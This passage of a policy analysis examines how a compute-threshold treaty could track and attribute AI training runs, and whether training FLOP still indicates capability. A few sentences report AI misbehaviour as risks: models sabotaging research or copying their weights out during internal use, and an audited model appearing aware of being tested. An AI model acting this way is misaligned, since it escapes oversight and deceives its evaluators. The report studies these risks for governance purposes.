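These estimates measure how far the released models were behind, and the treaty body's lag could be longer or shorter. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's August model in December, but they learned about the November model within weeks.

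Neither chart gives FLOP, so a treaty body could learn from them that new models existed but not whether any had crossed T. In the discussion that backslashN started on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suggested that even Anthropic's strongest unreleased model might owe its lower loss to better methods rather than greater size.

The delay matters for safety as well as for record-keeping. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model could sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company while staff use it internally, or even during training. Stricter duties that began only after release would come too late to address these risks.

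### How much a run can grow during the lag

If the largest runs grow by a factor of G each year, and the latest figure on record is y years old, the leading run is about G^y times the size of the recorded one. With fivefold growth and a nine-month lag, that is

5^0.75 ≈ 3.3

Epoch AI still put annual growth for leading language models at fivefold in its November 2026 update, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold.

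| Lag | Growth 4× a year | Growth 5× a year | Growth 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The fivefold rate is the trend since 2020, and it may no longer hold. xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in July 2025. A year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, yet Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. Either the largest runs stopped growing so fast or outsiders failed to identify the bigger ones. The public record doesn't show which, so multiplying an old figure by the trend may not give the current one.

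Spending on compute gives a partial check on how fast the largest runs are growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much computing every year, capacity is growing roughly sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. The largest run could grow more slowly, because the companies can also use that capacity for more runs, experiments or customers.

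The leading companies may also be unable to keep growing this fast. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the world's total AI computing capacity, and that their growth will depend more on chip production as their share of that capacity rises. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest runs grew at that rate, they would double in size during a nine-month lag.

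For a treaty with one fixed threshold, the lag matters only once per state, when the state's largest run first passes T. The United States would stay in the upper tier however out of date its figure was. The multiplier works better for a state that already hosts large runs than for one with no large data centre. A state without one could go from almost nothing to 10²⁶ FLOP in one step when a new site opens, and no growth trend would predict the date.

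The lag would do more damage under a moving threshold. Suppose the upper tier includes every state whose largest run is within a factor of ten of the world's largest. If the treaty body's figure for the world's largest run is 3.3 times too low, the threshold will be too, and some states will keep heavy duties they should no longer have.

### When the developer should report

A treaty can shorten the lag by requiring developers to report to their governments, and governments to report to the treaty body. The table applies four reporting rules to the invented run. It again allows the state 60 days to contest the figure, and assumes the government passes on each report immediately.

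| Report due | Treaty body learns by | State moves up by | Days after crossing T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before training starts | 2 December 2026 | 31 January 2027 | −20 |
| Two weeks after crossing T | 6 March 2027 | 5 May | 74 |
| Two weeks after training ends | 14 July | 12 September | 204 |
| Two weeks after release | 12 September | 11 November | 264 |

Reporting after release is the easiest rule to enforce, because the model's existence is public. The treaty body would learn of the run only 16 days sooner than by waiting for outside analysts, though it would get a better FLOP figure. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but these summaries need not include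 FLOP.

Reporting after training would cover unreleased models, and the total would be final or nearly final. It would also support a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a newly trained internal model for AI research, an idea 机器之心 attributes to Amodei. But developers decide when training has ended, so a company could postpone the report for months by continuing to add RL. The treaty would therefore need a second deadline tied to first internal use.

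The EU's AI Act can require earlier notice. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10²⁵ threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers plan large runs in advance, so the second condition can start the two weeks before training begins. However, the Act mainly governs models that companies place on the EU market, and it may not cover models kept purely for internal research. A treaty that copied the deadline would have to apply it to those models too.

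The United States planned to ask for earlier notice. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information on current and planned training "on an ongoing basis". In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a schedule under which companies would have notified it every quarter of any run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the schedule.

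Under that proposal, the developer in the example would have reported its January run in mid-October 2026, about four months before crossing T. But because reports are quarterly, if the developer had decided on the run in early October, just after the quarter ended, it would not have had to report the run until mid-January, two weeks after training began.

### Advance notice and changed plans

Advance notice gives inspectors time to arrange access, install meters and tell the developer which copies of the weights to save for later checks. On a very large cluster, only advance notice may arrive in time. SpaceX's Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. If the developer then had two weeks to report the crossing, the run could reach about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the deadline.

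However, planned runs can be delayed. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to an essay by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It did so to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. A treaty that reclassified a state on the planned start date would have acted before the run began. Other runs shrink or fail. A run planned at 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that stops at 6 × 10²⁵ never crosses T, but a state reclassified because of the plan would stay in the upper tier permanently unless the treaty had a look-back window.

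A developer could also announce a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid having to give notice, then extend the run past the threshold once it was under way. A treaty body that relied only on plans would miss the extension, so the treaty also needs to require a report when a run crosses the threshold.

The two reports could have different effects. The notice before a run starts would open the site to inspection and let the state prepare for the heavier duties, and the developer would have to correct the notice if its plans changed. Crossing the threshold would then trigger the reclassification. If the run were cancelled, the state would have undergone some inspections but would stay in the same tier. The formula for M(s, t) could therefore continue to count only computation that had taken place.

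The date of the crossing would still be slightly uncertain. If a treaty adopted the Commission's 30 per cent margin, a developer's records could put the invented run at exactly 10²⁶ FLOP when the true figure was between 7 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶. At 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, that is up to 15 days either way, slightly more than the EU's notification period. The treaty could avoid most disputes by requiring the report at 70 per cent of T.

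Companies will worry about rivals learning their plans, and a start date and planned size are more sensitive than a figure for a finished model. The treaty body could keep the notice confidential until the crossing. Evaluators working inside the companies could also check that the notices are complete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposes giving such evaluators access similar to that of employees. They could notice an unreported run while it was still going on and, if the treaty allowed it, tell the treaty body.

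In a state without large data centres, construction gives even earlier warning. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The treaty body could use that time to agree on reporting arrangements with the government, which may have no law requiring a foreign developer to tell it anything.

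## Which state does a run belong to when it crosses borders?

The treaty needs an attribution rule to decide which state a run counts against. Without one, a treaty body may know exactly how many FLOP a run took and still not know which state's score to change. The right state is obvious only when a domestic company trains its models in domestic data centres. Leading developers already spread single runs over several sites, and some companies rent chips abroad or belong to foreign parents.

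### How one run can use several sites

Developers usually spread a run over several sites with a method called data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model. At every step, the developer divides a batch of text among the sites, and each site calculates how its part should change the weights. The sites then exchange these changes, combine them and update every copy before starting on the next batch. This keeps the copies identical, but the sites need very fast links because at every step they exchange about as much data as the model contains.

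Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models this way, using several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the run made 93 per cent of the progress it would have made without failures, compared with 97 per cent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. OpenAI also used several data centres for GPT-4.5, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

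Developers rarely publish the distances between their sites. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 used two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. In 2024 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described another group of Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa. Three of them are about 15 miles apart, and another is about 50 miles away. If these are typical, the largest multi-site runs have so far stayed within one country.

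Training runs can be split across longer distances. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, roughly the distance from London to Berlin. Training ran at over 96 per cent of its speed in a single data centre, though with only about 3,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, considers a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as many as Grok 4, spread across 23 US sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds of computation. The model would have 72 trillion 16-bit weights, so neighbouring sites would exchange about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits per step. At 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, the exchange would take about 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds because of the distance, which would add less than five per cent to the training time. The network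 would cost about $410 million, under one per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

Running such a network across an ocean would be harder. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, can carry 2 × 10¹⁴ bits per second, according to Epoch AI. Over that cable, each exchange would take almost six seconds, longer than the computation itself. A model with two trillion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, would need only 0.16 seconds per exchange, but it would use the cable's entire capacity. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because extra sites bring more points of failure and more permits to arrange.

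Low-communication methods need much less data to pass between sites. In one such method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps before the sites combine their results. If all n sites start from the weights θ and site i ends up with θᵢ, a simple version of the update is

θ(new) = θ − α × (1/n) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

With α set to 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' copies. Developers often get better results by also carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates.

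Sites can train for up to 500 steps between updates with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). This cuts the data they exchange by a factor of 500. The loss grows with the number of sites. A model trained at eight sites would need about 1.5 times as many FLOP to be as good as one trained at a single site, so its state would get a higher score for an equally good model.

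Google DeepMind has since developed a version in which a central synchroniser combines the changes from a minimum number of sites without waiting for the rest, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains. The company used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, Douillard reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026). The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that nations could use the method to contribute their own data centres to a shared run without sending sensitive data to a central facility.

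### Runs without a central organiser

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed and decentralised training, which policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates sites that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many participants contribute their own chips without a central organisation coordinating them. A treaty body could ask the organiser of a distributed run for its records, but a fully decentralised run would have no organiser. In 2025, they found that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. Most networks still relied on a central server or on an organisation that assigned the work.

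Open runs over the internet are also still small. The largest one known from 2026 produced Covenant AI's 72-billion-weight model, Covenant-72B. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Participants could join and leave freely, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. By the formula 6 × P × D, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. A later open run, finished in June 2026, took only 3.08 × 10²² FLOP (*Agora*, 2026).

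Epoch AI calculates that the largest runs of this kind have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Covenant-72B, a run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of 2027. Epoch AI believes the internet could support such runs but is less sure that organisers could gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

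### Five attribution rules and one run

Let a(r, s) be the fraction of run r that the treaty counts against state s. The state's score is then

M(s, t) = max { a(r, s) × C(r) }

over all runs up to time t. Suppose a US company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and performs 70 per cent of the computation in the United States and 30 per cent in a Gulf state. The threshold T is 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither state has hosted another large run. The table shows each state's score under five possible rules.

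| Attribution rule | What counts against a state | US score (FLOP) | Gulf state's score (FLOP) | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | The part of the run performed there | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Neither |
| Location of the developer | The whole run, if the developer has its head office there | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0 | United States |
| Ultimate control | The whole run, if the developer's ultimate parent is there | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0 | United States |
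| Possession of the weights | The whole run, if a complete copy of the finished model is there | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ or 0 | Both, or the United States |
| Full counting | The whole run, if the state is involved in any of these ways | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Both |

Splitting the run by location leaves both states in the lower tier, even though the United States would have moved up if the company had trained a smaller model entirely at home with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Splitting a run can also keep its parts below the reporting thresholds.

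Location is still the easiest of the five to check. Data centres are hard to hide or move, and a developer can work out each site's share from its training records. Google DeepMind's synchroniser, for instance, receives a count of the tokens each site has processed. If the model in the example uses 400 billion weights per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens, the US sites process 35 trillion of them and the Gulf site 15 trillion. Putting these numbers into 6 × P × D gives the two scores in the table.

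The shares also depend on which training stages count. Generating attempts for RL requires little communication, so developers can do it far from the main cluster. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 with RL on more than 800 machines or clusters, and those that generated attempts used four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. If the Gulf site in the example only generated attempts and the treaty left this work out, the whole run would count as 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the United States would stay in the lower tier even under the control rule.

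Rules based on the developer or its parent avoid splitting the total, but they depend on company structure, and a company can move its head office much faster than anyone can build a large data centre. A rule based on the parent also fails if the parent's home state hasn't joined the treaty, because the run would then count against no member. The location of the computers that manage a run is even less informative. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes a demonstration in which engineers managed chips in Quebec and Atlanta from a system in Frankfurt that had no AI chips of its own. A rule based on that system's location would attribute its training runs to Germany.

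Under the possession rule, a state's score could depend on the training method. With data parallelism, the Gulf site has a complete copy of the model when training ends, so the state's score is 1.2 × 10²⁶ unless the company removes the copy. Pluralis, the company behind the June 2026 internet run, has developed methods that divide the weights among participants, so no single machine needs to hold the whole model. Possession can also change after training. A developer that published the weights would put every state with a downloaded copy in the upper tier, even states that had never trained a model.

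Full counting would attribute every large run to at least one state, but it would also count runs against states that had barely taken part. If Covenant-72B had been two hundred times larger, a participant with eight chips could have moved its country into the upper tier. Counting the same run against two states is not in itself a problem, because a largest-run trigger never adds states' scores together. It would only distort a total of the world's training compute.

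### A London developer with an American parent

Google DeepMind has its head office in London and belongs to Alphabet, a US company. If Epoch AI is right that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on chips in the United States, the location and control rules would both attribute the run to the United States. A rule based on the developer's head office would instead attribute it to the United Kingdom.

Which state a run belongs to could decide the UK's tier. Epoch AI expected Gemini 2.5 to have taken between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes the threshold T. If the run passed T, the British government would become responsible for a model trained in American data centres. It could question managers in London and review their safety plans, but it couldn't inspect the chips without American help.

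One could still argue for counting the run against the UK, because the researchers there know how to train such a model and could later use that knowledge at a British company or in the government. But Google DeepMind also has many researchers in the United States, and the location of its head office is weak evidence of where the people on a particular run worked. If the treaty is meant to measure expertise, it would be better to collect information about staff directly.

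### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

US export controls give Chinese companies a reason to train models remotely in other countries, and the US rule that took effect in November 2026 targets this remote access. Suppose a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia from an American cloud provider and uses it for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The location rule puts Malaysia in the upper tier and adds nothing to China's score, which would reflect only domestic runs even if a Chinese company trained its largest models abroad. Under the control rule, the run counts against China, even though the Chinese government may have no access to the building. Neither rule counts the run against the United States, although the American provider owns the chips and can cut off the customer. Full counting as the table defines it would also leave out the United States, unless the treaty counted chip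 ownership as a form of involvement.

To apply the control rule, the treaty body would need to know who the customer really is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes identity checks that would cover a cloud customer's beneficial owners, key personnel and stated purpose. It describes the checks as simple for a single provider but harder to coordinate between providers. The 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. In the Malaysian example, the provider would have the customer's details and billing records, and the treaty would have to require Malaysia to collect this information and pass it on.

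Malaysia would have some say in its own classification under the location rule, because its government can set conditions before approving a site or a large rental contract.

### Sovereign data centres under foreign operators

Some governments want AI data centres on their territory but rely on foreign companies to run them. One example is Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI announced in 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

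At a site like this, the attribution rules can give different answers for two runs on the same chips. If the foreign operator trains a commercial model for itself, the location rule assigns the run to the host and the control rule assigns it to the operator's home state. If the control rule considers only the developer's parent company, it assigns the run to the operator's home state even when the host government pays the operator to train a national model and keeps the weights.

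The treaty could define control for each run instead of for each company. The controller would be whoever can order the training, stop it and decide who receives the finished weights. Contracts usually specify who holds these powers, so inspectors could check the contracts. The host government would then control the run for its national model, and the foreign company would control the run for its commercial one. If they shared the powers, the treaty could name both as controllers.

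### A joint project of small states

Suppose four small states each contribute a data centre to one run. Each performs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and each receives the finished weights. Under the location rule, all four stay far below T. If the project's office counts as the developer, the state hosting it gets the full score and the other three score zero. Possession and full counting move all four into the upper tier.

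The answer depends on what the upper tier is for. Each of the four states would need 360 days to repeat the run with its own chips, so none is as capable alone as the project is. But all four have the model and need to protect its weights, and they could start another large run together at short notice. It therefore seems sensible to count the full run against each state and let them meet the heavier duties jointly, with one inspection arrangement and one team reviewing safety plans.

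Shared public computers raise a similar question. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a model with about a trillion weights on shared public infrastructure in the EU. If several governments had paid for such a machine, the location rule would attribute its runs only to the state that hosted it. A treaty could avoid dividing these runs among states by letting a regional body such as the EU join as a single member. But one large run in one EU country would then determine the classification of all the others.

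### Comparing the whole run with the threshold first

The location rule fails mainly because it divides the run before comparing it with T. A treaty could compare the whole run with T first and then decide which states to count it against. It could count the run in full against the state whose company controls it or, in a joint project, against every government that controls it. It could also count the run against any state that hosted at least a quarter of the computation.

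In the original example, the United States would then move up because its company controls the run, and the Gulf state would move up because it hosted 30 per cent of it. The Malaysian run would count against both China and Malaysia. A participant contributing eight chips to a run over the internet would not affect its country's tier.

The treaty should count any state whose own part of a run reaches T, even if that part is below the minimum fraction. In Epoch AI's imagined run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, an average site performs about four per cent of the work, but that is 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 22 times T. If one of those sites were abroad, a rule based only on fractions would not count its host state.

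The Gulf state could still complain that it moves up a tier after hosting only 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a neighbour with a domestic run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays in the lower tier. The best answer is that the Gulf state's data centre held a complete copy of the larger model, which somebody could steal. That risk is a good reason to require the state to guard the weights, but it doesn't show that the state could train such a model itself. A treaty mainly about theft could set the minimum share well below a quarter, while one about states' ability to build advanced AI should set it higher.

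## Does the size of a run still show how capable a model is?

When developers train models at about the same time with similar methods, larger runs still tend to produce stronger models. Run size is a much worse guide to capability across several years, or between developers whose methods differ a lot. A fixed threshold relies on both of those comparisons, so a treaty body could put states in the wrong tiers even if it counted the right FLOP, learned of the run in time, and assigned it to the right state.

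### Why drafters chose compute

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, gives the basic observation. The loss, a model's error in predicting text, falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. It follows a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A common version, with P weights and D training tokens, is

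L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors that come from having a finite model and finite data. Researchers find A, B, α and β by experiment. If a developer always divides its compute between P and D in the best proportion, the formula simplifies to

L = E + K / C^γ

where C is the number of FLOP and K and γ are constants. If γ were 0.15, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 29 per cent.

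Models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks, and from GPT-2 to GPT-4 larger runs produced much more capable models. But the constants in these formulas apply to one recipe, meaning one kind of data, model design and training method. When a developer improves the recipe, the same C gives a lower loss.

### How fast efficiency improves

Such improvements are called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains them with a graph of capability against training compute. An innovation such as better filtering of the training data shifts the whole curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute.

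Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the size of the shift. They first needed a measure of capability that covered several years, because models soon get nearly full marks on any single benchmark. They assumed that

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks put every model on one scale. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, at 2.65.

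They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with one recipe and several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

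e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result fits the growth in training compute. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better training recipes explain about 0.30 of that. Gaining the remaining 0.25 would take about 4.5 times as much compute each year, which is close to the actual growth of the largest runs. *My picture of the present in AI* gives algorithmic progress a larger share, perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of overall progress, but this is a guess.

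The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone would give a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best recipes at each date, instead of the most capable ones, and got about ninefold.

If the central estimate is right, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. Two years from now, a site with 5,000 H100-equivalents could train an equally capable model in 19 days, compared with 670 days today, and its state would score 2.8 × 10²⁴.

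States that start late may gain even faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median of these lines implies a 16-fold reduction each year, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

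A commenter on the version posted on LessWrong objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The commenter expects an analysis without these two models to agree with earlier estimates. This is a fair criticism of the 60-fold figure as a measure of progress in methods, but it matters less for a treaty, which has to deal with followers catching up with whatever the leaders trained, including inefficient models.

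| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate, pretraining only) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, best recipes) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI, expected catch-up) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |
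| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Small runs may not get the full benefit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help little or even do harm at small scales, but become more useful as runs grow. In Davidson's invented example, a method saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of four at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of improvement at every scale because they lacked the data to test it. If many innovations are like the one in Davidson's example, the smallest numbers in the table are too low.

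### Kaplan's argument

In the post that disclosed Anthropic's loss figures, Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer may eventually be able to stay at the frontier without a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it doesn't limit the speed of its research. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Sam McCandlish also attributed a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms.

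Anthropic's models are the best evidence that the size of a training run no longer reliably shows how capable a model is. Most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some of them advanced the state of the art. If Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is right, Anthropic trained stronger models about a year later with less than a fifth as much. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, so some of the strongest models may fall outside the definition.

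In the same way, a state with one very efficient developer could host a world-leading model and remain in the lower tier.

Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with capability scores. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues but a different scale. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
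|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable overall. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Ho and colleagues also rate o3 as more capable, scoring it 2.51 and GPT-4.5 2.09. By their value of k, that gap equals the gain from about twelve times as much compute. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length through large-scale RL, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure.

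### What loss shows about compute

The comparison is weaker evidence about FLOP than about loss. If two models share a training recipe, the one with the lower loss probably took more pretraining compute, but otherwise its lower loss may come from better data or a better design. A treaty that counted only pretraining could easily rank GPT-4.5 above o3. But RL also takes compute, and OpenAI has not published enough to show which model took more in total. The table therefore supports counting RL, but it doesn't show that a full count would rank the models wrongly. The Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP are better evidence on that point, because Anthropic's figure includes RL.

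OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining. The loss then fell quickly in 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and then applied two years of research and several increases in scale within a few months. If so, the fall in loss came from both larger runs and better methods, and the published numbers don't show how much came from each.

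METR found no matching acceleration in measures of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what this means. OpenAI also had only a small amount of held-out text for measuring loss, so part of the change may come from the measurement.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Something similar holds for FLOP. A very large run by a competent developer usually produces a fairly capable model, whereas a small run may produce a weak model or an excellent one. A run above the threshold T is therefore reasonable evidence for putting a state in the upper tier, but the absence of such a run is much weaker evidence for leaving it in the lower tier.

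Some people support replacing FLOP with pretraining loss. OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to agree on shared limits based partly on it. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, considers it much better than compute alone because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

Pretraining loss would be hard to use in a treaty between rivals. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token without making its models better. Developers could also make their loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite.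 They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, though perhaps not subtler versions. Kaplan adds that such tricks do a company almost no commercial harm, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. FLOP are easier to define, and a developer can't change a FLOP count with these tricks.

Kaplan expects developers to respond to a limit on pretraining by building smaller base models and doing much more RL, which he considers less safe. An automated audit of four recent Claude models gave the smallest, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, a score of 2.67, where lower is better. He calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware of being tested. If a treaty counted only pretraining, a government that wanted to stay in the lower tier would have reason to encourage the same shift toward RL.

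### What can be said for the indicator

On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would make algorithmic progress public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the discussion concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

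Vladimir Nesov replied there that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the methods that became available later in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a new model at Fable 5's level would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and one at Fable 5.2's level would take more.

Even if Nesov is right, the threshold doesn't stay useful for long. At a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency, a developer could match a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with only 10²⁵ FLOP after about 23 months.

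It is also true that compute remains a main input to research. Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research compute with the same labour would then speed up progress by about 37 per cent. Companies without enough chips can't test their ideas, so they are unlikely to stay at the frontier however clever their staff are. But this supports counting a state's total computing capacity rather than its largest run, because a company can do all its research in thousands of small experiments that wouldn't affect M(s, t).

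Defenders of thresholds can also argue for using them only as a first filter, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends. A filter may flag some harmless models without much damage. But as algorithms improve, capable models can be trained with less compute than the threshold, and nobody examines them. A filter therefore needs a lower threshold than a final classification does, and that threshold has to be lowered further as methods improve.

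### Lower, falling and relative thresholds

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for laws about large developers to use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, which spares small companies that train a single large model. A treaty should probably use the FLOP threshold alone, because a company-size test would miss a state where a modestly funded laboratory had reached the frontier.

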